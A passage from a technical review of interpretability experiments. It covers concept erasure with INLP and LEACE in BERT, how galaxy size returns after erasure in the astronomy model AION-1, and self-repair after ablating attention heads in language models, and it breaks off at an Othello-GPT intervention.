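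Lack of recovery can't be the whole explanation. No block remains after the last layer to restore anything, so removal there should do at least as much harm as removal at layer 11. In the original experiment, however, it did only 28 points more harm than random removal, compared with 41 at layer 11. Removal at layer 11 probably also disrupts other computations in the last block that use these directions.

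The mild effect in the lower layers could mean that the tags came back or that BERT did not need them there. The experiment in *LEACE* doesn't show which, because it measures word prediction and not whether probes can detect the tags in later layers. A small effect also doesn't always mean that a concept is irrelevant. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) used INLP to remove features from models that classify whether one sentence follows from another. The correct answer is known to depend on those features, but performance hardly changed.

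Elazar and colleagues had to apply INLP to one layer at a time because applying it to several layers turns the model's output into gibberish. LEACE changes the representations little enough that it can be applied at every layer.

### Which results depended on INLP

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, reran part of the original study with the erasers INLP, LEACE and *mean projection*. For each tag, mean projection projects out the difference between the mean vector of words with that tag and the mean vector of all other words. This removes 12 directions for the 12 coarse tags, compared with 240 for INLP in their rerun. Fokkens and Sommerauer had a stake in the comparison because they had helped develop mean projection.

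The table shows how accurately BERT predicts words after each eraser removes coarse part of speech at the last layer, and after the same number of random directions are removed. Without any edit, accuracy is 94.1% with words visible and 57.0% with words masked.

| Eraser | Visible: tags removed | Visible: random removal | Masked: tags removed | Masked: random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, original study | 61.9% | 89.7% | 33.3% | 54.6% |
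| INLP, rerun | 73.0% | 90.2% | 33.3% | 54.3% |
| Mean projection | 86.9% | 94.1% | 48.6% | 56.9% |
| LEACE | 90.2% | 94.0% | 50.4% | 56.7% |

Results from all three erasers support the original conclusion that BERT uses coarse part of speech to predict words, but the effect is much smaller than it appeared with INLP. The gap between removing the tags and removing random directions shrinks from 28 points in the original study to 4 with LEACE when words are visible, and from 21 to 6 when they are masked.

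The evidence from INLP was weaker for the two finer sets of labels. One divides part of speech into 45 tags, and the other describes each word's grammatical relation to the rest of the sentence. In the rerun with words visible, INLP removed more than 600 of the 768 dimensions for either set. Accuracy fell below 15%, but removing as many random directions lowered it even further, so the drop can't be attributed to the loss of these labels in particular. Elazar and colleagues had found a clear effect for the 45 tags, with an accuracy of 12.3% against 56.5% for random removal, but the rerun did not reproduce it. Mean projection and LEACE did lower accuracy more than random removal for both sets. After LEACE removed the 45 tags, for example, accuracy was 71.0%, compared with 94.0% for random removal.

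The choice of eraser also changes which words seem to depend on part of speech. All three erasers reduced accuracy on determiners by 68 to 79 points. INLP also reduced it by 44 points on particles, such as the "to" in "to go", and by 22 on prepositions. Mean projection and LEACE did not reduce accuracy on either group. These figures are rough because, judging by the percentages, some groups seem to have contained fewer than ten words.

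The check with the true labels distinguishes less clearly between the erasers. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues added the coarse tags back and retrained the output layer, accuracy with words visible was between 96.5% and 97% for every eraser. This is higher than in unedited BERT, so the added labels and retraining can make up for more than the missing tags. The erasers differed more on grammatical relations, where accuracy was 87.1% after INLP and nearly 97% after the other two.

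Neither Dobrzeniecka and colleagues nor Belrose and colleagues trained probes on later layers, so the recovery figures from 2020 come from INLP alone. INLP's damage should make a concept harder to recover, yet tags still returned after removal in the first seven layers, so a smaller eraser would probably allow at least as much recovery. The large losses are less certain, because INLP had removed about a third of the stream's dimensions. That could account for part of the poor recovery after removal in the upper layers with words visible and at layer 2 with words masked.

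## Galaxy size in the astronomy model AION-1, erased after the first block

Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, used LEACE and then probed the later layers, which none of the BERT experiments did. They removed one direction from the activations of AION-1, a transformer for astronomical data, so that no linear probe could predict a galaxy's apparent size from the average of its token activations. After the next attention step, a new probe could predict the size almost as well as without the edit.

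### The model and its task

Parker, Lanusse and colleagues (2025) trained AION-1 on more than 200 million observations of stars, galaxies and quasars from five surveys. They converted images, spectra and single measurements into tokens, hid some of the tokens, and trained the model to predict them from the others. Zhang and colleagues studied the encoder of the smallest version. This encoder has 12 blocks with 12 attention heads each, and a residual stream of 768 numbers per token.

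The task was to predict a galaxy's *redshift*. The expansion of the universe stretches light on its way to Earth, and the redshift is the fraction by which the light's wavelength has grown. Astronomers use it to estimate the galaxy's distance. They can measure redshift precisely from a spectrum, but spectra take a lot of telescope time, so for most galaxies they estimate it from *photometry*, the galaxy's brightness through a few colour filters.

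The encoder received nine photometry tokens for each galaxy, eight for its brightness in different filters and one for the amount of Milky Way dust in front of it. The encoder could also receive an image as a 24 by 24 grid of tokens, for a total of 585. Zhang and colleagues kept the encoder's weights fixed and trained a small network, the *readout*, to predict redshift from the encoder's output. They measured accuracy with $R^2$, the share of the variation in redshift that the predictions account for. Perfect predictions score 1, and always guessing the mean scores 0. On 13,551 test galaxies, the readout scored 0.869 with photometry alone and 0.931 with photometry and images.

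Images can help estimate redshift because a galaxy looks smaller from farther away. Its surface brightness also falls with redshift $z$ by a factor of $(1+z)^4$, so at a redshift of 0.3 only about a third remains. Soo, Moraes and colleagues (2017) found in *Morpho-z* that adding size, shape and surface brightness to photometry from five filters improved redshift estimates only slightly. But with three filters, these measurements recovered almost all the accuracy lost by dropping the other two.

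To measure size, which they call spatial extent, Zhang and colleagues compared the light from the centre of a galaxy with its total light:

$$\Delta m_r = -2.5 \log_{10}\!\left(\frac{F_{\text{fibre}}}{F_{\text{total}}}\right)$$

Here $F_{\text{fibre}}$ is the red light that would enter an optical fibre pointed at the galaxy. The Legacy Survey's *Tractor Catalog Format* defines it for a fibre 1.5 arcseconds in diameter and a typical amount of atmospheric blurring. A galaxy with half of its light inside the fibre scores 0.75, and one with a tenth inside scores 2.5. The fibre would collect at least 37% of the light from each galaxy in the most compact fifth of the test set, and at most 16% from each in the most extended fifth.

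The readout's predictions depend on galaxy size. Zhang and colleagues replaced each galaxy's image with either a small round blob or a blurred copy, keeping the brightness in each filter the same. $R^2$ fell to 0.556 with the blobs and 0.766 with the blurred copies, both lower than with no image. The blobs did more harm for extended galaxies ($R^2$ of 0.309, against 0.671 for compact ones), while the blurred copies did more harm for compact galaxies (0.540, against 0.793 for extended ones). These opposite trends would be hard to explain if the images had harmed predictions only because they looked unnatural. But a blob also lacks the galaxy's shape and colour pattern, so size may not account for the whole loss.

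### One direction removed after block 1

Most of what the image contributes to the redshift prediction enters the stream in block 1. When Zhang and colleagues replaced each galaxy's image with another galaxy's, $R^2$ fell to −0.13. When they restored only what block 1 had added to the stream in the original run, $R^2$ returned to 0.931. They therefore placed the eraser directly after this block.

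For a measured quantity such as size, LEACE removes a single direction. The formula is the same as for the ruler, except that $\sigma$, the vector of covariances between each activation and the size, replaces the mean difference $\delta$.

Zhang and colleagues averaged the 585 token vectors of each training galaxy after block 1 and estimated the mean $\mu$, the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and $\sigma$ from these averages. They then applied the edit to each token separately and ran the remaining 11 blocks as usual. The edit only multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant, so averaging the edited tokens gives the same vector as editing their average. LEACE's guarantee therefore covers the average, which is also the input to their probes.

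As a control, they fitted a second eraser after shuffling the sizes among the galaxies. This eraser also removes one direction, but one unrelated to size.

The table shows $R^2$ for newly fitted linear probes at several stages.

| Stage | Size, unedited | Size, erased | Redshift, unedited | Redshift, erased | Redshift, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 output, where the eraser acts | 0.903 | 0.000 | 0.820 | 0.715 | 0.819 |
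| After block 2's attention | 0.912 | 0.909 | 0.823 | 0.817 | 0.823 |
| Block 2 output | 0.915 | 0.910 | 0.836 | 0.817 | 0.830 |
| Block 6 output | 0.934 | 0.918 | 0.890 | 0.852 | 0.884 |
| Encoder output | 0.936 | 0.913 | 0.918 | 0.865 | 0.908 |

Galaxy size returns almost completely within half a block of the erasure. The edit covered the whole residual stream at every position, so the model re-derives size from something the eraser left in the tokens.

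### Readable again, but less useful

Redshift recovered less well. At the encoder output, the probe reached 0.865 after erasure, compared with 0.908 with the control eraser and 0.918 without any edit. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the recovered size information does not fully replace what they erased.

The loss in redshift probe performance almost disappears and then grows again. It falls from 0.105 at block 1 to 0.006 after block 2's attention, then rises to 0.054 at the encoder output. The paper describes the recovery as partial because the loss is smaller at the end than at block 1. After block 2's attention, the probe improves by 0.095 in the unedited network but by only 0.048 in the edited one. Most of the final loss therefore arises in the later blocks, which add about half as much readable redshift information as they do in the unedited network.

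One likely reason is that a new probe is trained after the edit, while the later blocks keep their original weights. Suppose that size normally sits in coordinate 1 of the stream, and that block 3 multiplies this coordinate by a fixed weight to improve its estimate of redshift. If block 2 writes the recovered size to coordinate 2 instead, a new probe can recover size fully by putting its weight on coordinate 2. Block 3 still uses coordinate 1, which no longer contains size, so it can't use size to improve its redshift estimate.

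Zhang and colleagues do not establish whether the encoder recomputes the erased representation or forms a different one. To test this, one could fit a size probe on the unedited stream after block 2's attention and apply it, without refitting, to the edited stream. If the probe still worked, size would be back in its old direction.

Damage to other information could also explain part of the lasting loss. Distant galaxies tend to look smaller, so the direction that covaries with size probably carries other clues to redshift. The control can't rule this out, because its direction has no particular connection with size or redshift.

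The edit may also have distorted individual tokens. The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how the token averages differ between galaxies, but tokens within a single galaxy can differ much more, for example between its centre and the empty sky around it. In directions where the averages hardly vary, $\Sigma^{-1}$ is large, so the formula can move a single token a long way. These shifts largely cancel in the average, so a probe at block 1 would not detect them, but later blocks use the individual tokens. This may be why the control eraser lowers the redshift probe's score by only 0.001 at block 1 but by about 0.01 at the end.

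Another experiment in the study gives more direct evidence of such distortion. When Zhang and colleagues fitted an eraser on the averaged output of one attention head, even the shuffled control harmed the predictions more than setting the head's whole output to zero. For that head, they switched to an eraser fitted on individual tokens.

The 0.865 may also understate the harm to the model's predictions, because it comes from a probe fitted after the edit. The trained readout, like the later blocks, has fixed weights and could lose more accuracy.

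### What an average over tokens can hide

Size returned in block 2's attention, the step that combines information from different tokens. An invented example with two tokens shows how attention could restore it on its own. Let $z$ be a galaxy's size, scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, and let each token hold two numbers.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the eraser | $(z, z)$ | $(z, -z)$ | $(z, 0)$ |
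| After the eraser | $(0, z)$ | $(0, -z)$ | $(0, 0)$ |
| After attention to token 1 | $(0, 2z)$ | $(0, 0)$ | $(0, z)$ |

The tokens' second coordinates, $z$ and $-z$, cancel in the average. An eraser fitted on the averages therefore removes only the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged in both tokens. A probe on the average then fails completely. But an attention head in the next block can attend to token 1 and add its second coordinate to both tokens. The average is now $(0, z)$, and a linear probe can recover the size without error.

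The head adds a nonzero multiple of $z$ unless it attends equally to both tokens. For example, with 90% of its attention on token 1 and 10% on token 2, it adds $0.9z - 0.1z = 0.8z$.

A weighted sum is enough to recover the size here, unlike in the network with the ruler, because a linear probe can still read the size from each token on its own. This is consistent with LEACE's guarantee, which does not cover individual tokens.

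Something similar could happen in AION-1. Of two equally bright galaxies, the larger has a dimmer centre and brighter outskirts, so size affects central and outer tokens in opposite ways. The model can also distinguish between tokens, because Parker and colleagues add position and data-type embeddings to each one. The photometry tokens could hold even more information that the average misses, since they make up only 9 of the 585 tokens averaged. If each held $64z$ and each image token held $-z$, the average would be zero.

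Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation, but some of their other results show that averaging hides information in AION-1. They took the output of head 3 in block 1, kept its image tokens separate, and fitted a redshift probe on a compressed version. This probe reached an $R^2$ of 0.762, compared with 0.570 for a probe on the averaged output. For the brightness inside the fibre, which is one half of the size measure, a probe on a single token at the centre of the image reached 0.701, compared with 0.629 for a probe on the average.

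The unedited network also shows how much of the size measure one attention step can compute. A probe on the averaged embeddings predicts size with an $R^2$ of 0.577 before block 1 and 0.892 after block 1's attention. Block 2 may perform a similar computation on the edited tokens. But attention is nonlinear, because its weights depend on the tokens' contents, so block 2 could also have decoded size from a nonlinear trace, as later blocks probably do with part of speech in BERT.

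The difference between averages and tokens matters to users of such a model because they may not read out a plain average. Parker and colleagues describe two ways to condense the encoder's output into one vector per galaxy: a plain average, or a weighted sum whose weights come from a trained attention layer. An eraser fitted on averages protects only against linear probes of the plain average, even at the layer where it acts. That protection does not cover the readout that Zhang and colleagues trained, which uses attention.

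### Twelve heads with overlapping information

Zhang and colleagues also tried to remove size by ablating attention heads. Head 1 of block 1 seemed the obvious target because a linear probe on its averaged output predicted size with an $R^2$ of 0.767, while no other head in the block exceeded 0.643. The head's output also varied mainly along one direction, which tracked each image token's distance from the centre.

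Yet setting head 1's output to zero lowered the readout's $R^2$ by only 0.0005 overall, and by less than 0.002 in each fifth of the galaxies ranked by size. In a less disruptive test, Zhang and colleagues took pairs of galaxies with nearly the same redshift but very different sizes, and replaced head 1's output for one galaxy with its output for the other. This moved the prediction by less than 1% of the difference between the two galaxies' original predictions.

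The other eleven heads carry much of the same information as head 1. A probe on those eleven reached 0.771, about the same as a probe on head 1 alone, and a probe on all twelve reached 0.891. Removing any single head other than head 1 from the twelve-head probe lowered its score by at most 0.006. This redundancy probably explains much of the null result, although self-repair, in which later components change their output to offset an ablation, could also contribute.

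Head 3 matters most for redshift, although its output gives the least accurate reading of size among the twelve heads, with an $R^2$ of 0.448. Setting its output to zero lowered the readout's $R^2$ by 0.052, compared with 0.003 for the next most important head. When Zhang and colleagues instead kept head 3 and replaced the other eleven heads' outputs with fixed averages, the readout's $R^2$ was still 0.928.

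So the prediction hardly depends on the heads that make size easiest to read in block 1, even though it depends on size. Later blocks can perhaps get the information they need directly from the image tokens. Ablating a head leaves those tokens' embeddings in the residual stream, where a later head can read them, which is a form of bypass. The LEACE edit changed the embeddings, but it may have left enough differences between tokens for a similar computation.

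Zhang and colleagues do not know what head 3 computes. It matters most for galaxies that contain a lot of dust, and the amount of dust can be read from its output better than from that of any of the other eleven heads, though only with an $R^2$ of 0.264. When they erased dust information from its output with the eraser fitted on individual tokens, the $R^2$ fell to 0.014, but predictions for the dustiest fifth of galaxies got no worse than with a shuffled control.

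They also erased a quantity that the readout should depend on, the difference between its predictions with and without the image. This lowered $R^2$ by 0.019 more than the control did, so the method can detect when the readout uses something in head 3's output. That makes it more credible that the readout does not use the linearly readable dust information there.

### Erasers for individual tokens and for every block

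Fitting the size eraser on individual tokens should reduce the distortion, but one eraser shared by all tokens would still miss the second coordinate in the two-token example. That coordinate's covariance with $z$ is +1 at token 1 and −1 at token 2, which averages to 0 when the fit pools both tokens, so LEACE leaves the coordinate unchanged. In general, pooling the tokens gives the same $\sigma$ as averaging them and changes only $\Sigma$, so a shared eraser removes the same direction whether it is fitted on individual tokens or on their average.

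A stricter test would fit a separate eraser at each of the 585 positions. No linear probe could then read size from any single token, or from a weighted sum of tokens with the same weights for every galaxy, because a sum of terms that have zero covariance with size also has zero covariance with size. Block 2's attention could then restore size only through its nonlinear parts, which are the normalisation before it and the dependence of its weights on the galaxy. If the probe's score still returned to about 0.9, the recovery would not depend on linear information that averaging had hidden. If the score stayed near zero, the original recovery would probably have come from differences between tokens that averaging had hidden.

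Erasing size at every block would instead test how well AION-1 can predict redshift when size is never linearly readable between blocks. Erasing it only from block outputs would not be enough, because size returned in the middle of block 2, where the MLP could use it before the next eraser. A thorough test would need a second eraser in each block, between attention and the MLP, and would need to fit both erasers separately at each position. Erasers fitted on averages could leave the same kind of differences between tokens for each attention step to use.

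## Attention heads in language models, removed one at a time

Unlike erasure, which removes a direction from the residual stream and leaves every component running, ablating an attention head removes one component's output and leaves its input intact. Later layers still receive the information in that input, so a later head may be able to perform the same function.

Researchers usually measure an ablation by its effect on the model's output, without training probes on later layers. This makes the results harder to interpret because an output can recover even if the deleted information never comes back. In AION-1, ablating a head may have done little because other heads in the same block carried the same information. The experiments below instead concern self-repair by later components.

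### Direct and total effects

A language model ends by multiplying the final residual stream by an *unembedding matrix*, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score called a *logit*. Just before this step, a normalisation (LayerNorm or a close relative) divides the stream by a scale $S$, which is proportional to the stream's length as a vector. Since the stream is the sum of the embedding and all component outputs $C_i$, the logit of a token is also a sum, apart from a constant:

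$$\text{logit} = \sum_i \frac{w \cdot C_i}{S}$$

Here $w$ is the token's row in the unembedding matrix. Each term is the *direct effect* of one component, the amount its own output adds to the logit. The *total effect* of an ablation is the change in the logit when the later layers run on the altered stream, so it also includes everything that later components do differently.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure self-repair as the gap between the two:

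$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. In their example, a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token. Ablating it removes that 0.5, but the logit falls by only 0.2, so self-repair is 0.3.

A gap of this kind can arise without another component taking over the head's function. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, studied a four-layer model in which six heads in the third layer cancel 90.7% of what one head in the first layer writes. When they hid that head's output from the six heads, 91% of it was still in the residual stream after the third layer, compared with 12% normally. The early head has a sizeable direct effect on some logits, but the later heads cancel most of it in every ordinary run. Ablating the early head would also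 stop most of the cancelling, so those logits would fall by much less than the direct effect suggests.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Kevin Wang and colleagues found the earliest known case of self-repair in GPT-2 small. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. Three *name mover heads* copy the name to the last position, where the model predicts the next token. When Wang and colleagues ablated these three heads, other heads, which they called *backup name mover heads*, began to contribute the name.

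Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. The logit of the correct name normally exceeds that of the other name by 2.57. Ablating the three name movers changes this lead by only 0.28. Ablating them together with the eight known backup heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. They also ablated the name movers while holding the backup heads they had identified at their original outputs. The lead then fell sharply, so the answer stays correct after ablation because these heads change their outputs.

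McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model with 32 layers. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated whole attention layers instead of single heads:

1. Run each prompt normally and record the direct effect of every attention layer and MLP on the logit of the model's top answer.
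2. Replace one attention layer's output at the last position with its output on a different prompt. Repeat this with 15 different prompts.
3. Let the later layers run, record their direct effects again, and add up the changes.

For most prompts and layers, ablating a layer reduced the answer's score by less than the layer's direct effect, even though ablation may also disrupt later layers. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. McGrath and colleagues named this compensation the *Hydra effect*, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one.

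Much of the compensation came from late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the top answer. When an ablation removed an attention layer that promoted this answer, the MLPs lowered its logit less. At middle layers, this change and the compensation by other attention layers together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The response was most predictable at layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variance in the downstream changes. Almost all of the response at that layer came from the MLPs rather than from other attention layers.

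McGrath and colleagues illustrate the difference with an output $y = x + f$, where $x$ is the component to be ablated and normally equals an input $u$. If $f = -x$, then $y$ is zero with or without the ablation, because $f$ erases what $x$ writes. If $f$ is normally zero but supplies $u$ when $x$ is missing, then $y$ is always $u$. The ablation has no total effect in either case, but only in the second does a later component supply the missing content.

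Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads form because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training sometimes breaks components, which would favor networks that tolerate the loss.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda tested whether self-repair also occurs when a single head is removed, and outside narrow tasks. They ablated each head of Pythia-1B in turn on a million tokens of its training data, and ran similar tests on other Pythia models, GPT-2 and Llama-7B. Because most heads matter for few tokens, they focused, for each head, on the 2% of tokens where it had the largest direct effect.

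Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but it was partial, so ablating them still lowered the correct logit a little. Self-repair also varied widely between tokens. For some there was almost none, and for others ablation raised the correct logit. In some heads with large direct effects, the direct effect hardly correlated with the loss from ablation. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single clean explanation and identified two mechanisms that each account for part of it.

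#### How a change of scale offsets a deletion

The final normalisation can restore part of a logit even when no attention head or MLP comes after the ablated head. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, and the head contributes 0.5 of it.

1. The head's output points partly in the same direction as the rest of the stream. This is common when the head has a large direct effect, because other components tend to favour the same token.
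2. Ablating the head therefore makes the stream shorter, say from 51 units to 50. A replacement output from an unrelated prompt is unlikely to lengthen it again.
3. At the old scale, the logit would fall from 10 to 9.5.
4. The normalisation now divides by a scale that is smaller by the same factor, so it multiplies every remaining contribution by $51/50 = 1.02$.
5. The logit becomes $9.5 \times 1.02 = 9.69$. It has fallen by 0.31 instead of 0.5.

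In general, if $S'$ is the scale after the ablation,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

The first term is the repair. It can be large relative to a head's direct effect because it acts on the whole logit, which many components contribute to.

Scaling a vector doesn't compute anything new about the input. It also restores less of the correct token's lead over a rival than of its logit. Suppose the head contributes nothing to a rival token's logit of 8. The correct token's lead is 2 before the ablation and would be 1.5 after it at the old scale. At the new scale, the rival's logit rises to 8.16 and the lead is 1.53. Rescaling has therefore restored 38% of the correct token's lost logit but only 6% of its lost lead.

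When Rushing and Nanda replaced the output of one head in Pythia-160M with its output on another text, the normalisation scale shrank on 91% of the selected tokens. It shrank on all of them when they set the head's output to zero. Zeroing the output of a head in the model's last attention layer sometimes raised the correct logit, even though the head had been contributing to it. Only the normalisation could have caused this, because the model runs attention and MLP in parallel, so no other component comes after that head.

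Across models, rescaling offset around 30% of a head's direct effect in many layers. Rushing and Nanda calculated a percentage for each token, capped it between 0 and 100 because extreme values otherwise made the average meaningless, and averaged the results. They treat the 30% as evidence that the mechanism matters, not as a precise estimate. The figure is a share of the direct effect, although the paper sometimes describes it as a share of the self-repair.

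#### Neurons that stop erasing

Another part of self-repair comes from individual MLP neurons that normally cancel some of what a head writes. If a head adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron subtracts $0.7x$ in response, the net contribution is $0.3x$. Ablating the head removes both effects, so the logit falls by $0.3x$ rather than $x$, and self-repair is $0.7x$. Rushing and Nanda call this *anti-erasure*.

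A few neurons can have a large effect. For one head in Llama-7B, the neuron with the largest response in the final MLP offset at least 10% of the head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases, although that layer has 11,008 neurons. The neurons involved vary with the text. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors for more than 16% of tokens. Many other neurons changed slightly in both directions and partly cancelled out, so the few large responses are only part of what the layer does.

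### Ablation as a dose

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that self-repair has a simpler explanation than these results suggest. On this account, the later components always respond to the ablated component in the same way, rather than switching on after an ablation. How much they seem to compensate depends on how far the ablation shifts that component's activation.

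An ablation tests only one replacement value, so it can't distinguish a component that switches on from one that responds in proportion. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the size of the push. They gave four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed in a single detail, and asked for a verdict. In each model, they found one or two neurons that accounted for 53 to 57% of the verdict. They set these *core* neurons to

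$$a(\lambda) = m + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,(a - a'),$$

where $a$ is the neuron's activation on the statement, $a'$ is its activation on the partner statement, and $m$ is the midpoint between them. A *dose* of $\lambda = 1$ leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron its partner's value.

Ordinary ablations fall at uncontrolled points on this scale. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Setting it to the mean of 2 is a dose of 0. Setting it to zero is a dose of −2 on the true statement, which goes well beyond what the false statement would produce, and a dose of +2 on the false statement, which strengthens the original signal. An experimenter may think of zeroing the neuron on both statements as one deletion, but it affects the two verdicts differently.

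At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much 81 later directions contributed to the verdict. These were mostly single neurons that they had selected because their weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "wrong". The contributions roughly followed a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

The slope $\gamma$ differed reliably from zero for 68 of the 81 directions. It was negative for 52 of these, meaning that they opposed whatever the core wrote. Ahmad and colleagues call these 52 directions *counterweights*. The other 16 passed the core's signal on. One counterweight in Gemma-2 9B lowered the support for the correct verdicts by 2.1 in the unedited model and raised it by 1.1 at a dose of −1. It opposed the core in both cases, but at a dose of −1 the core favoured the wrong verdict.

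Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at $\pm\tfrac12$ with an $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model. Straight lines between neighbouring measurements predicted them even better, so the response is smooth but not exactly linear. Slopes also tended to be steeper where the later direction's input weights lined up with the core's output, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82, which supports the claim that the coupling exists before any intervention.

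#### How much of the earlier evidence this affects

Ahmad and colleagues retested only one of the earlier findings, the name mover circuit in GPT-2 small. They applied doses to two name movers and measured the circuit's ten heads in later layers. Seven of the ten followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. These included five of the seven backup heads that the intervention could reach.

The steepest slope by far, −0.89, belongs to a head that researchers already knew to suppress the token the model is about to predict. This is nearly three times the combined slopes of those five backup heads. Much of the compensation in this circuit may therefore come from weaker suppression rather than from heads that begin to supply the name.

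The explanation has not been tested for the Hydra effect or for single heads on ordinary text, where Ahmad and colleagues present it as a conjecture. They also acknowledge that their results do not rule out components that become active only after an ablation.

Their results don't refute the LayerNorm mechanism either. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response in the three counterweights they checked, but their intervention swaps in a value from the other statement, or an exaggerated version of it, which need not reduce the residual stream's norm. Deleting a head often does reduce it, and they recommend controlling for scale in deletion experiments.

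Gong and colleagues provide evidence against a cruder version of the critique, in which any disturbance of the right size would trigger the backup heads. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change to the output. They then ranked the other heads by how much more important each became after an ablation. When they ablated the real name movers, a known backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. When they ablated the matched sets, it did so 40% of the time, slightly worse than chance. The backup heads therefore respond to the loss of a particular signal. This fits the account of Ahmad and colleagues, in which each slope describes a response to one core.

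### Whether the missing information comes back

If later layers counteract changes to the stream, they should also counteract additions. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) observed this in Llama-3.1 8B in *Detecting the Disturbance*. They added a vector for a concept, such as "origami", to the stream at one layer and compared each later layer with an unedited run. The difference along the added direction shrank roughly exponentially, and the stream as a whole became more similar to the unedited one. A skip connection would carry the vector forward unchanged, so the outputs of later blocks must have counteracted it.

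Such opposition also occurs without any edit. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream on ordinary text. In five of seven model families, adjacent layers tended to write in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. The strength of a layer's correction also depended on what the previous layer had written. GPT-2 was one of the two exceptions, so this pattern can't explain its backup heads.

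Hahami and colleagues tested only additions, but a simple calculation shows what the same opposition would do after a deletion. Suppose a coordinate of the stream holds a concept $z$, and each of the next three blocks subtracts 30% of the coordinate's current value.

| | At the edit | After one block | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | $z$ | $0.7z$ | $0.49z$ | $0.34z$ |
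| 5 added | $z + 5$ | $0.7z + 3.5$ | $0.49z + 2.45$ | $0.34z + 1.7$ |
| $z$ deleted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The added 5 fades to 1.7. The gap between the deleted run and the unedited run shrinks by the same proportion, from $z$ to $0.34z$, but only because the unedited network loses most of $z$. The deleted run therefore appears to recover, even though its coordinate never holds $z$ again. The fading of injected vectors is a reason to expect the effects of a deletion to shrink, but it isn't evidence that later layers re-derive what the deletion removed.

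Information about an added vector can also become easier to read while the vector itself fades. Hahami and colleagues added a vector to one of five sentences and asked the model which sentence it was. Reading the answer directly from the stream at the last position gave the right sentence 28% of the time at layer 4 and 72% at layer 20. The model had converted the vector into an answer that no longer depended on the vector's original direction.

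The same reasoning applies to late MLPs and neurons that stop erasing. They raise the logit by subtracting less, and the normalisation raises it by scaling up what is left. Neither effect requires information about what the deleted head had written.

Backup heads, by contrast, do supply the name. Rushing and Nanda found that these heads also copy names in other texts, even without ablation. In the original task, the heads began copying names when given the stream that the name movers read. Ahmad and colleagues found that the strength of a later head's response correlated with how well the name movers' output aligned with its query weights, which help determine where the head attends. The strength did not correlate with alignment to the value weights, which determine what the head copies. This evidence is suggestive at best, because it covers only ten heads, but it fits a simple account in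 which the name movers' output affects where a backup head attends, and the backup head copies the name from its original position in the sentence.

This is bypass rather than re-derivation, because the ablation did not change the name at that position. The increased contribution of attention layer 20 in the Chinchilla model could have the same cause, since McGrath and colleagues edited only the last position and left the facts at earlier positions in place. They leave open whether layer 20 replaces the features that layer 18 would have written or only layer 18's contribution to the logit.

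To help settle this, one could ablate layer 18, train a probe for the missing features on the residual stream after layer 20, and repeat the test with attention to earlier positions blocked. If the features returned only when that attention was available, layer 20 would be copying them from earlier positions. If they also returned when it was blocked, later layers would be recomputing them from what remained at the last position.

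## Othello-GPT and an idiom translator, edited at several layers

If later layers can copy a concept from an unedited token position, researchers can respond by repeating the edit at every later layer. Two studies did this at selected positions. One edited a network trained on the board game Othello, replacing one represented value with another instead of erasing it. The other erased a concept from translation models' representations of idioms.

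### A disc that changes colour

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 by 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. It receives the moves so far, one token per move, and predicts the next move. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time.

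The legal moves depend on the current board, which the network never receives as input. Li and colleagues therefore trained probes to predict from the activations whether each tile was black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of tiles, while a probe with one hidden layer misclassified only 1.7% at layer 7.

To test whether the network uses this information, they changed the colour of a single tile. Let $x$ be the activations at the last position, $p(x)$ the probe's output and $B'$ the board with the changed tile. They repeatedly applied the step

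$$x' = x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial L(p(x), B')}{\partial x},$$

where $L$ is the cross-entropy between the probe's output and $B'$, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. Unlike an erasure, this edit makes the probe report a particular wrong colour, so any return of the old colour is easy to see.

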